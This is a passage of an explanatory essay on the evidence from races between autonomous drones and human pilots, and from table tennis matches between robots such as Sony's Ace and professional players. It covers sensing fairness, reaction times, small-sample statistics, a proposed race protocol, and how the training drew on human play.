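Sensing was much less equal in Zurich. Motion capture gave the policy the position and velocity of every rival, including those behind it, while the pilot had only the view from his drone's camera. Kaufmann and colleagues had called such comparisons unfair in 2023, and two of them, Leonard Bauersfeld and Davide Scaramuzza, also co-wrote the 2026 study. Geles and colleagues say that switching to cameras would put pilots and machines under comparable constraints. Training with noisy and missing measurements taught the policy to tolerate bad data, but did not limit the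 information it received in the race.

The flights in Abu Dhabi give a rough idea of how much motion capture helps. Bosello and colleagues' drone averaged 4.44 seconds a lap with it and 4.65 without, though the second average comes from only six laps. The best laps were almost identical, at 4.39 and 4.40 seconds, so comparing only best times would have missed the effect. The difference in averages reflects only the benefit of knowing the drone's own position accurately, and knowing every rival's position may matter more in a crowded race.

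The machine also has an advantage in reaction time. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, recorded the eye movements and commands of 21 experienced pilots in a simulator and found an average delay of 220 milliseconds. Swift's delay was 40 milliseconds. At 22 metres per second, a drone travels about four metres in the 180-millisecond difference.

Whether a test should offset the machine's faster reactions depends on what it is meant to measure. Fast reactions are part of the machine if we want to know whether it can beat a person at drone racing. But they are a confounder if we want to know whether training taught it to handle opponents well, and a fair test of that would delay everything the policy observes.

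Geles and colleagues delayed the policy only at the start, by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds after the signal. Swift had no such delay in its races against the champions and left the podium 120 milliseconds before them on average. Even with the delay, the 2026 starts differed, because the autonomous drones began from a hover while the pilot preferred to launch from a podium. In solo trials, the policy's best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster than the pilot's, and its best three-lap time was 1.04 seconds faster. Once both had built up speed, their best single laps differed by only 0.09 seconds. These figures may come from different runs, so subtracting them gives only a rough estimate, but they suggest that nearly all of the policy's lead came from the start.

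It is hard to give humans and machines equal practice. A policy can train for millions of simulated steps without tiring, but a pilot arrives with years of racing experience. Schaepper had two hours of practice and already knew the track from two earlier studies. The pilots who raced Swift had a week to practice. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), an early study of autonomous flight, gave its pilots ten laps. It also tested moving the gates as a way to limit knowledge of the course. On a fixed track, the pilots were faster than the machine but failed more often. With moving gates, the machine crashed no more than before, while the professional pilot did slightly worse because the layout had become unpredictable.

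The Abu Dhabi league comes closer to equal sensing. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, a release about the January 2026 event, states that the autonomous drones had one forward-facing camera and one inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The rules banned satellite positioning and every other external positioning system. In the release, the organisers call this a "like-for-like" comparison, which slightly overstates the similarity. The human pilot sits in a chair and can't feel the drone accelerate, so the inertial sensor gives the machine information the pilot lacks. The sensor rules also don't equalise weight, thrust or reaction time.

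The human pilots and the drones both knew the course. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim, the pilot in the 2026 final, knew it by heart. Bahnam and colleagues explain that their drone, the 2025 winner, found its position by comparing camera images with a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes it as flying without a preloaded map.

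A member of the team that built the autonomous drone in the 2026 final told Khaleej Times that Kim could recover after a crash and their drone couldn't. If the rules let both sides keep flying after a crash, this is a difference in ability and doesn't make the contest unfair.

### What nine races can show

In that final, the machine won four races and lost five. Suppose that it had the same unknown chance of winning each race, independently of the others. The Wilson interval gives a range of chances that are reasonably compatible with the result. For $k$ wins in $n$ races, the formula in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) can be rearranged to give the endpoints as

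$$\frac{1}{n + z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Four wins in nine give a range of 19 to 73 per cent, so the machine might be much worse than the pilot or much better.

*VoLo* (2026) points out that a simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ with $\hat{p} = k/n$, is unreliable for small samples with rates near 0 or 1. For 13 successes in 13 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 77 to 100 per cent.

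| Result | Source | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wins in the 2026 final, 4 of 9 | Business Wire | 44% | 19–73% |
| Swift's wins against three pilots, 15 of 25 | Kaufmann and colleagues | 60% | 41–77% |
| Solo trials the policy completed, 13 of 13 | Geles and colleagues | 100% | 77–100% |
| Duels the policy completed, 5 of 5 | Geles and colleagues | 100% | 57–100% |
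| Mixed races with human–machine contact, 1 of 9 | Geles and colleagues | 11% | 2–43% |
| Flights completed by a faster network, 5 of 7 | Bahnam and colleagues | 71% | 36–92% |
| Flights completed by a slower network, 38 of 43 | Bahnam and colleagues | 88% | 76–95% |

A best-of-nine series stops as soon as one side has five wins, so the number of races depends on their results. For a test that stops early, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid no matter when the test stops. This final went to the ninth race, so the Wilson interval is a reasonable approximation. Winning the final is weak evidence of who is better, because a machine that won 60 per cent of single races would still lose a best-of-nine series 27 per cent of the time.

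Zero is an especially tempting number to overread. There was no contact between the pilot and a machine in the four races with three drones. If the chance of contact in each race is $p$, four races pass without contact with probability $(1-p)^4$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 53 per cent per race. To bring that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 races without contact, and to bring it below 1 per cent would take 299. Even these figures assume that both sides stay in the air, and in the four Zurich races the pilot passed only 49 gates out of 84.

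Comparing two training regimes takes even more races. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to detect the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent four times in five. By the same calculation, about 20 trials per policy would be enough to distinguish 50 from 90 per cent. Geles and colleagues raced only their league policy against the pilot, so their races don't show whether league training works better against a human than the alternatives.

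Simulation can't easily make up the shortfall. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated completion times predicted real ones well, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator didn't model vision errors accurately. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that adding simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the simulated and real results are closely related, but doesn't reduce it if they are unrelated.

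### Twelve results from four races

All of these calculations assume independent trials. The twelve machine results against the pilot came from only four races, and a collision between two drones spoils two results at once. A standard correction for groups of $m$ related results is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Here $n$ is 12 and $m$ is 3. If the correlation were 0.5, the twelve results would carry as much information as six independent ones, and if it were 1, as much as four. Four races are too few to estimate $\rho$, so the safest approach is to treat each race as one trial. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, which could apply to several races flown with the same equipment.

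The right thing to count also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a robot's ability to handle unfamiliar objects should be judged by the number of objects tested, however many times it tried each one. In racing, a claim about one policy against one pilot depends on the number of races, a claim about champions in general on the number of champions (one in the 2026 Zurich study), and a claim about a training regime on the number of policies trained with it. The 64,000 simulated races give very precise results for the policies tested, but they included only four from each regime.

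### Ratings, pilots and rematches

If many people and machines raced each other, a rating system could combine the results. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, the expected score of player $A$ against player $B$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Players gain points when they score better than expected and lose points when they score worse. Ratings make use of indirect evidence, since two pilots who have never met can be compared through the policies they both raced. But they can't create precision. The interval for four wins in nine translates into a machine rated anywhere from about 250 points below the pilot to 175 above.

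Using a single rating assumes that a policy's strength is consistent across opponents. If policy A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, all three would settle at the same rating, which would predict an even contest in races whose winner is certain. Ratings earned only against other policies would not show whether a policy loses to humans. Ratings based on wins also leave out crashes, unless the organisers score them separately.

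The choice of pilots can affect the result more than the choice of controller. On the same track, the other two professionals in Bosello and colleagues' study averaged 6.51 and 7.71 seconds a lap, roughly 40 to 60 per cent slower than Kim. The same drone would have seemed far better than them but about equal to him. Champions are the right opponents for testing speed, but weaker pilots may be more informative for testing how a policy copes with unfamiliar behaviour, because they make mistakes that champions don't.

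Rematches are useful, but they don't repeat the same trial, because both the pilot and the machine may change. In the 2026 final, Kim often let the autonomous drone take an early lead and flew clean lines while he waited for it to crash. A pilot can discover such a tactic after a few races, which changes the machine's chance of winning later ones. Bahnam and colleagues' team used one network in its quarter-final and a faster one in the next two rounds, so it won the knockout with two policies.

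### A protocol for a mixed race

A convincing contest could be fairly small if its organisers planned it around these problems.

1. Publish the claim, the main measure and the rules for contact before the first race. The rules should cover double crashes and whether a damaged drone may continue.
2. Freeze the policy for the whole series. If the team changes it, start a new count.
3. Match weight, thrust, batteries and starting position. Limit the policy to onboard sensors, or run some races with motion capture and some without, to measure its effect.
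4. Invite ten pilots of different standards and have each race the policy six times. Sixty races without contact would put the limit on the contact rate just under 5 per cent if the races were independent, and somewhat higher if each pilot's races resemble one another.
5. Have the pilots race each other under the same conditions. Schaepper finished every solo trial and crashed often against machines, but without races against other people we can't tell whether machines were the reason.
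6. Randomise the order of opponents and starting places, and report the results race by race so that readers can see whether the pilots improved.
7. Ask a referee to assign fault from trajectories that don't identify the machine.
8. Report every start, including crashes, with the number of races, pilots and policies beside each percentage. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) shows that the same percentages can support very different conclusions when the number of trials changes.

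## What happened when learned drones raced human pilots?

Between 2022 and 2026, autonomous drones raced expert pilots in two studies from the University of Zurich and at two public events in Abu Dhabi, and came out ahead in all but one. But in many of these races, the pilot was several metres behind or had already crashed, so the scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how a drone copes with a person flying next to it.

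### Swift against three champions

In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann and colleagues held the races over three laps of a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. The hardest part was the Split-S, in which a drone flies through a high gate, drops through a half-loop and comes back through a second gate directly below. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, the Drone Racing League's 2019 world champion; four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, then a three-time Swiss champion.

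Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human race, flown by Vanover. Swift gained time at the start, where it accelerated harder towards the first gate, and in tight turns, but it wasn't faster everywhere on the track. In the Split-S, the pilots were quicker going in and coming out, but Swift was faster overall because it turned more tightly and overshot less. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises its path over a longer stretch of track than pilots, who plan about one gate ahead.

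None of this involved the opponent, which Swift couldn't observe. Geles and colleagues say that Swift led throughout every race it completed, which is hard to reconcile with the two races it lost because it was slower than the pilot. Perhaps those races ended when the pilot crossed the line, before Swift could finish. The claim is safest if limited to the races Swift won by finishing, in which it never had to overtake the pilot.

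Swift lost the other eight races by crashing, four times into a gate and four times into the opponent. The rules let a racer continue after a crash if the drone could still fly, but this helped the human pilots more because Swift had not learned to recover. A collision that left both drones able to fly could therefore end only Swift's race. If both drones were out, the one that had got further won.

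### The 2025 knockout in Abu Dhabi

MonoRace, the drone from Delft University of Technology that won the 2025 knockout, raced two laps of a track with 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. The organisers supplied the drones and didn't let teams track them from outside or measure the course precisely. MonoRace reached 28 metres per second there. The team's control networks are tiny, each with three layers of 64 neurons. They send commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, without the simpler onboard controller that the Zurich drones use.

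*Science Robotics* published the study on 14 October 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, puts the race in November 2025, but Bahnam and colleagues, who took part, date it to 11 and 12 April. Live Science reports a time of 16.56 seconds for MonoRace's fastest run, which comes from the drone's own position estimate. The organisers' radio timing gave 16.59 seconds.

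MonoRace beat three former world champions in a row, whom the organisers list as Vicent, Killian and Yuki. Their finishing times are missing, so there was probably no duel in which both drones finished. Platonair, the fastest pilot in the knockout, never raced MonoRace. He set his time of 19.14 seconds in a heat between the two beaten semi-finalists.

The knockout showed that one team's system could beat these pilots, but other autonomous drones did much worse on the same supplied hardware. Killian beat the drone from KAIST, a South Korean university, and Yuki beat team Fly For Future's drone.

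MonoRace could not detect or avoid another drone. Whether this mattered in the duels depends partly on whether both drones flew through the same gates, which the description of the format as a "head-to-head race" doesn't make clear. Bahnam and colleagues remark that the lack of collision avoidance did not hamper MonoRace against the pilots. The drones probably shared the gates, since that remark would be odd if they had flown separate courses.

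If they did, the main danger was at the start, because a drone that pulls ahead in a short race won't meet its opponent again. Suppose the fast drone flies at a constant speed $v$ and the slow one at $w$. The fast drone catches the other from behind after

$$\frac{v}{v-w}\ \text{laps}.$$

With the best times of MonoRace and Platonair, this comes to about seven and a half laps, and the race had only two.

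The event also included a race between four autonomous drones, in which MonoRace came third. It took off first and flew fast, but hit one of the slower drones it had to lap. Bahnam and colleagues state that it was more than twice as fast as the slowest drones. At that speed, it would lap them before finishing its second lap. TII Racing, which would face Minchan Kim the following January, won the race, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*.

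Within two days, the same system won three one-on-one races against champions and failed in a race with more drones. Its speed had kept it clear of a single opponent, but in the larger race that speed brought it up behind slower drones.

### The January 2026 final

TII Racing is the team of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. It had the fastest autonomous drone at the second championship. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* gives its best lap as 12.032 seconds, 0.8 seconds faster than the Delft team's. TII Racing then lost the final to Kim by five races to four.

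Kim's tactic was to let the machine lead and wait for it to crash. If he won only when it crashed, it must have crashed in at least five of the nine races, but Khaleej Times describes the crashes as rare. Either they were more common than that, or Kim won some heats on speed. A list of times and crashes for each heat would show which.

The tactic also suggests that the machine had become faster relative to Kim. In the hangar tests of Bosello and colleagues, Kim was faster, averaging 5.80 seconds a lap to 6.02 for TII's drone, so he had less reason to stay behind it. The drone's lap times were far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 for Kim's. That consistency didn't help in the duels, where most of the drone's crashes were collisions with him.

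Reports differ on who led the deciding heat. Khaleej Times reports that Kim kept his distance from the turbulence of the drone ahead, which means the machine led for at least part of the race. DroneLife (2026) and DroneDJ both say Kim was leading when the machine hit a gate, but their wording is so similar that they may share a source, so they shouldn't count as independent accounts. All three reports could be true if Kim overtook the machine before it crashed.

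The likely cause of the crash depends on which drone was ahead. If the learned drone was in front, it hit the gate in undisturbed air, and its own speed or sensing is the most likely explanation. If it was behind, the air from Kim's propellers could have contributed.

It is also unclear whether this was a contest against a learned controller. In the system that Bosello and colleagues published in 2025, neural networks find the gates in the camera image, but two other programs, neither of which learns by trial and error, control the flight. A conventional program calculates the fastest path through the gates beforehand. During the flight, a model predictive controller repeatedly predicts the drone's motion over a short period and picks the commands that keep it closest to that path.

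TII must have changed at least part of this system by January, because the system used a stereo camera and the rules allowed only a single-lens one. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a team member who co-wrote the 2025 study, told Khaleej Times that "we train our models with disturbances". Those models could be a learned control policy or networks that only process camera images. The final is good evidence that a champion could still beat a very fast autonomous drone, but we can't count the result for or against reinforcement learning without knowing how TII's drone chose its commands.

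### The Swiss champion against one machine and against three

By 2026, Schaepper had won five Swiss titles. He returned to the Split-S track to race the policies of Geles and colleagues, which had trained with opponents. The drones lined up on an arc, one metre apart and equally far from the first gate, and Schaepper chose his own place among them. A race was again three laps, or 21 gates. The table shows the published completion rates as numbers of gates and includes the races without a human pilot.

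| Drones in the race | Races | Gates passed by machines | Gates passed by the pilot | Machines' best first lap | Machines' best finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 13 | 273 of 273 | – | 5.540 s | 16.065 s |
| Two machines | 3 | 126 of 126 | – | 5.651 s | 16.308 s |
| Three machines | 3 | 189 of 189 | – | 5.624 s | 16.167 s |
| Four machines | 3 | 229 of 252 | – | 6.079 s | 16.811 s |
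| One machine and the pilot | 5 | 105 of 105 | 56 of 105 | 5.763 s | 16.280 s |
| Three machines and the pilot | 4 | 231 of 252 | 49 of 84 | 5.998 s | 16.639 s |

Learned drones won all five duels against Schaepper and all four of the larger races. He came second in one of the larger races, after two learned drones collided with each other, and last in the other three. Counting each drone separately, the learned drones placed ahead of him in 15 of their 17 starts.

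Schaepper had won three of his nine races against Swift on the same track, but there were too few races to conclude that training with opponents made the difference. A pilot with a one-in-three chance of winning each race would still lose five in a row 13 per cent of the time. The drones also differed. Swift weighed 870 grams, had a thrust of 4.1 times its weight and relied on its own camera. The newer drones weighed a quarter as much, had more thrust for their weight and received their positions from motion capture.

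The duels probably involved little close racing. The machine's best first lap against Schaepper was 0.29 seconds faster than his. At its average racing speed of about 14 metres per second, it would be about four metres ahead after one lap, far beyond the 20-centimetre range of the proximity penalty. These best laps may come from different races, and the one contact in the duels shows that the drones sometimes met. Still, once the machine led by a few metres, its ability to avoid a human pilot's drone mattered very little.

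The machines did slightly worse in the larger races, apparently because of the number of drones rather than the presence of a human pilot. With four drones in the air, the machines passed 231 of 252 gates when Schaepper flew one of the drones and 229 of 252 when all four were machines.

Schaepper passed an average of 12 gates per race, so for much of the time the drones were racing only each other. When three drones raced without a human, they passed every gate in all three races. Schaepper's presence may have made the early part of the race harder, and his absence may have made the rest easier. The totals can't separate these effects, so they don't prove that the policy handles a human as well as it handles a copy of itself.

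The lap times suggest that crowding slowed the machines mainly early in the race. Their best finish against the pilot in the larger races was 0.57 seconds slower than their best solo finish, and a slower best first lap accounts for 0.46 seconds of that. With four machines, the first lap accounts for 0.54 of the 0.75 seconds lost. At the start, all four drones head for the same gate, and at least some have to slow down or take a longer path.

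### What a crowd adds to a duel

In a duel there is one pair of drones that can collide. In a race between four there are six. If every pair had the same chance $q$ of colliding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision among $N$ drones would be

$$1-(1-q)^{N(N-1)/2}.$$

A 5 per cent risk in a duel would become 26 per cent with four drones.

When three machines race one pilot, three of the six pairs are two machines and three are a machine and the pilot. But the machines stay close to one another lap after lap because they fly copies of the same policy at almost the same speed, while the pilot tends to drop behind or crash. So it isn't surprising that in the Zurich races two machines collided with each other and none touched the pilot. A larger race of this kind tests how a policy handles copies of itself more than how it handles a person, and most of the policy's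 training opponents were earlier copies of itself.

Schaepper's opponents were all machines. He said that they held tighter formations than human pilots could easily sustain, and that a dense group made overtaking harder to plan. His results in the larger races therefore reflect the difficulty of following three very similar drones as well as their speed. None of the four contests raced one machine against several human pilots.

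Some evidence suggests that the Zurich policy anticipates other drones. Geles and colleagues examined its value network, which estimates future reward during training, using a real overtaking move in the Split-S. When they varied the drone's position in the calculation and held everything else fixed, the estimated reward fell both near the opponents and in the space they were about to enter. This shows that training had produced a useful estimate of danger, but the successful overtake is better evidence that the policy acted on something similar. Geles and colleagues saw several such moves in their real races, although they were infrequent because all the drones flew so close to the fastest possible line.

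The four-drone races in Abu Dhabi were a different test from the races in Zurich because the drones came from different teams and flew at different speeds. No drone in Zurich was fast enough to lap another. MonoRace's collision in 2025 happened when one drone was lapping another.

A four-drone race in January 2026 went even worse. Khaleej Times reports that two drones clipped gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course, and only one completed the track. The newspaper says the race was probably the first of its kind, but the Delft team had flown in such a race nine months earlier. The organisers' release on Business Wire credits the Delft team, which won one of the two multi-drone finals, with strong planning among several drones. If the race Khaleej Times describes was one of those finals, the winner may have needed only to stay in the air, and the win would be poor evidence of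 that kind of planning.

A duel mainly tests whether a machine is fast and reliable enough to beat a person, and it tests how they interact only briefly, at the start. Interaction lasts longer in a race with more drones, because a drone that pulls ahead of one opponent may catch up with another. How much such a race reveals about human opponents depends on how many of the other drones have human pilots and how long they keep racing.

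### Why so many crashes ended at a gate

Opponents caused fewer of the learned drones' crashes than one might expect in a race. Swift lost eight races by crashing, and in four of them it hit a gate. Reports from Abu Dhabi mostly describe gate strikes and sensing failures. In simulations by Geles and colleagues, however, collisions between drones were the main cause of crashes for every training regime except the version without the attention encoder.

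Much of this difference probably comes from sensing. The simulated drones received noisy but generally good measurements of their own and their rivals' positions, as the real Zurich drones did from motion capture. A drone that must estimate its position from a camera can hit a gate even on an empty track.

MonoRace shows how. Its accelerometer could measure up to 16 times the acceleration of gravity, and vibration combined with hard turns pushed it past that limit, most often in the Split-S. The readings then became badly wrong, and so did the drone's estimate of where it was. An acceleration error $\Delta a$ that lasts for a time $t$ shifts the estimated position by

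$$\Delta x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\, t^2$$

if nothing corrects it. With an error of 22 metres per second squared, the estimate is off by 69 centimetres after a quarter of a second. From the centre of a gate to its edge is only 75 centimetres.

The Delft team chose the same figure, 22, as its threshold. When the measured and predicted accelerations differed by more than that, the drone switched to the prediction from its physical model. The network that won the team's time trial had crashed in two of its four flights with the uncorrected accelerometer. With the correction, it completed its three remaining flights. Three flights can't establish a new success rate, but the team also replayed the data from a crash in the Split-S. In the replay, only the corrected estimate showed that the drone was in danger, heading for the lower gate.

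The cameras' long cables also picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. In one, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed one gate before hitting the next.

Reinforcement learning did little to prepare the controller for these failures. Guido de Croon, one of the Delft researchers, told Live Science that the training simulator contained no vision, because the control network receives an estimate of the drone's state from a separate system. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that the network treats this estimate as perfect. Random changes to the simulated motors and aerodynamics trained it to fly drones that behaved unexpectedly, but couldn't prepare it for errors in its estimated position.

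Even a small weakness of this kind can lose races. A drone that gets through each gate 99 per cent of the time finishes only 80 per cent of 22-gate races, assuming its success at each gate is independent of the others. A pilot who makes the same number of mistakes but can recover from some of them will finish more often.

The evidence about disturbed air is weaker. Al Shehhi told Khaleej Times that air from a nearby drone can affect the sensors on TII's drone and make it lose control, and that unfamiliar lighting can affect its camera. She knows the system, but the article includes no measurements to support her explanation. Among the human pilots, Vanover felt turbulence when he tried to keep up with Swift, and Kim complained of "dirty air" in the January final.

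These complaints came from people flying near or behind a machine, where its wake is. A machine that leads from the start mostly avoids other drones' wakes. The Zurich policies were trained with simulated downwash, but Geles and colleagues call the airflow model very coarse. They tested its effect with drones circling at 2.5 metres per second, about a ninth of their top racing speed, and did not compare race completion with and without the model.

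Disturbed air also makes it harder to count crashes by cause. A drone is quite likely to hit a gate if another drone pushes it off its line or a wake shakes its sensors, because gates are the narrowest parts of the track. The crash is then recorded as a gate collision, even though the opponent contributed. Some failures that look unrelated to racing against people may therefore have started with the other drone, and only flight recordings like the one from the Split-S crash can show how many.

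## What has table tennis shown about facing people who adapt?

In table tennis, every stroke except the serve responds to a ball the opponent chose to send, and the opponent immediately sees how the robot handles it. A racing drone, by contrast, can be fast enough to leave its opponent behind, in which case the race doesn't show how it copes with one. *Analysis of Technical–Tactical Actions in High-Level Table Tennis Players* reports that players hit the ball more than 30 times a minute and rest for less than 15 seconds between rallies. An opponent who suspects a weakness can therefore test it again on the next point.

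Suppose that a share $D(k)$ of the opponent's shots are of type $k$, and that the robot returns a share $p(k)$ of them. Its overall return rate is

$$R = \sum_k D(k)\, p(k)$$

Engineers choose the mix of shots a table tennis robot faces in training, but in a match the opponent chooses it and can change it between points. If a robot returns 90 per cent of topspin balls and 60 per cent of backspin balls, it will return 75 per cent against an opponent who mixes the two evenly. An opponent who notices the difference and sends only backspin can cut that to 60 per cent. The robot's chance of returning three balls in a row then falls from 42 to 22 per cent.

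In theory, table tennis offers a robot a protection that racing doesn't. A match is a two-player zero-sum game, so the equilibrium guarantee applies. A champion could study a robot at equilibrium for a year without pushing its average result below the equilibrium level, as long as the robot's simulator was accurate. The robot could still lose on average to a champion who hits harder or moves faster than it can. But the robots described here mostly learned to hit good returns, which need not bring them anywhere near an equilibrium.

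### Google DeepMind's robot of 2024

In 2024, Google DeepMind presented the first robot with a learned control policy that could play full competitive games against people it had never played before. It won 13 of its 29 matches, beating every beginner and 55 per cent of the intermediate players but losing to everyone at the advanced levels. The robot couldn't serve, so its opponents served every point.

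Skilled players discovered that the robot struggled with backspin, and they could exploit that weakness whenever they needed a point. The robot tracked which of its skills were working against the current opponent and adjusted its choices during the match, but this doesn't help much if none of the skills can handle the incoming ball.

The training relied heavily on people. The team recorded the position, speed and spin of balls in human play and trained the robot in simulation to return them. They then had the robot play people, added the new balls to the collection and trained it again. Each round brought the simulated $D$ closer to what people do, so the result is a poor guide to controllers that have only played artificial opponents. Popular Science's *Google set up two robotic arms* describes the team's later set-up without people, in which two robot arms play each other.

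### What Ace measures and controls

Ace, a robot from Sony's research division Sony AI, went much further. It has eight joints, two of which slide the arm around its side of the court, and its racket can reach 22 metres per second. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second. Three more sensors, which register only changes in brightness, use moving mirrors to follow the ball and measure its spin. A neural network steers the swing, and the joints receive new commands 1,000 times a second.

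Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts Ace's delay from sensing to movement at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second would cross the 2.74-metre table in about 137 milliseconds if nothing slowed it. A person who waited to see such a ball before reacting would be too late, so players also have to read their opponent, while Ace can mostly wait for the ball.

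Peter Dürr, who leads Sony's Ace project, said the company built an Olympic-sized court to give players a "level playing field" (Fortune, *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping-pong*, 2026). The contest is still uneven, because Ace gets a measurement of the ball's spin during every rally and human players don't.

Training used a privileged critic, which works like the value network of the Zurich drones but also receives the exact state of the simulated ball. The policy receives only imperfect sensor readings, like those it will get on the real court. The critic judges the policy's strokes more accurately than the policy could, and the policy learns to combine its readings and anticipate the ball's path.

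A separate part of the system picks a skill at random for each shot. The 2026 version has nine skills, which combine three directions with three kinds of spin. The random choice makes Ace hard to predict, but protects it only partly when some skills are better than others. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the reinforcement learning went into skill and that tactics and strategy have room to improve. So Ace responds very well to each ball but adapts little to its opponent.

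### Did human play enter the training?

Sony's descriptions of how the robot learns are hard to reconcile. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says in *Inside Project Ace* that it "plays against itself to improve". Onmanorama quotes Dürr telling reporters that it learns "not from watching humans play". But Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* says the simulated training situations start from moments recorded in human play.

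Dürr's statement fits that description if people supplied the incoming balls and Ace learned its strokes by trial and error. Spranger's statement is harder to reconcile with it. Sony's technical descriptions mention a distribution of shots but not a simulated opponent, so he may only mean that the robot practises without people.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes the later version of Ace more clearly. The team added shots from the April 2025 matches and from internal assessments against professionals. They explain that Ace has to play progressively stronger people to collect experience of how they play.

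Ace is therefore a test of whether a policy trained on shots from some people can handle other people. This is easier than learning to handle people from artificial opponents alone, which Ace doesn't test. The stroke policy's transfer from simulation was still zero-shot, although some of its training data came from the kind of player it would face.

### The matches

The first published matches took place in April 2025, and the results appeared in *Nature* a year later. Nature Asia's summary, *Robotics* (2026), defines the five elite opponents as players with over ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week. The two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, play in the Japanese league. The game totals in the table come from SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, and the later results come from Sony AI.

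| Date | Opponents | Ace's results |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches and 7 of 13 games |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches, won 1 of 7 games |
| December 2025 | Two elite players, new to Ace | Beat both |
| December 2025 | Two professionals, new to Ace | Beat one, lost to the other |
| February to mid-March 2026 | Four professionals, no outside umpires | Beat three at least once |
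| Late March and April 2026 | Four professionals, outside umpires | Beat all four at least once |

The later opponents included Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, twice an Olympic silver medallist. Three of the eight professionals in 2026 had no current world ranking, though all had previously held one. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) gives a slightly higher count for that spring, reporting that the robot beat eight of nine professionals.

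On 25 March, Ace won all its matches against Kihara, half against Fumiya Igarashi and a third against Tonin Ryuzaki, so "beat at least once" covers very different results. A single match against Igarashi or Ryuzaki could have made Ace look better or worse than a professional.

The rules differed slightly from the official ones. For safety, the players and robot never changed sides. Some games ended 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead. According to Nature Asia, the 2025 matches followed the Japanese professional league's rules, which may explain those scores.

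The match format also seems to have changed. Ace lost six of its seven games against the professionals in 2025, so those must have been two best-of-five matches, while in 2026 Sony used best of three. Shorter matches help the weaker side only slightly. A player with a 40 per cent chance of winning each game wins 35 per cent of best-of-three matches and 32 per cent of best-of-five, so the new format can't account for most of the improvement.

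### A better robot, or a policy that copes with strangers?

The controller kept changing between the matches in the table, so the results don't show one controller learning to handle better and better people. Between April 2025 and spring 2026, the team replaced a collection of networks with one larger network, retrained it on shots from stronger players and corrected the simulator's physics. The team also fitted stronger motors, took more than 4 kilograms off the robot and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Nobody has reported matches with only one of these changes, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the new human shots.

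Results within a single event are better evidence of generalisation. Sony says that all eight professionals in 2026 were facing Ace for the first time, and Ace won at least one match against seven of them. This is reasonable evidence that a policy trained on some professionals' shots can cope with a professional who is new to it.

There is much less evidence about players who come back. Sony AI's (2026) press release gives December results only for the four players who were new to Ace, although two elite players, Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, also returned that month. Maki Shiomi played in both February and March 2026, and the share of matches Ace won against her rose from 75 to 100 per cent. She had three weeks in between to think about what she had seen, but the engineers could also work on the robot during that time.

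Much of Ace's improvement depended on people, including those who selected its serves. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) explains that the serves come from a search program rather than reinforcement learning. The program looks for racket movements that produce a fast or heavily spinning serve in simulation, and the robot then plays them back without correcting them during the serve. In one test, 54 of 100 planned serves worked on the real robot. Expert players then judged which serves were difficult enough to use in competition, and before the tournaments of March and April 2026 the team removed those that tended to lose points.

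Torrente and colleagues publish a 95 per cent range for Ace's chance of winning a point at each event, but each range pools all events up to that date. Working backwards from these ranges indicates that Ace won about 85 of 177 points (48 per cent) on its own serve in April 2025, and about 314 of 547 (57 per cent) afterwards. When the opponent served, Ace's share rose only from about 52 to about 54 per cent.

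Most of the measured gain came on points that Ace served, and the serve is the only stroke that isn't a response to the opponent. The small change on points the opponent served still reflects well on Ace, because professionals made up over a third of the later opponents, compared with about a quarter of the earlier ones.

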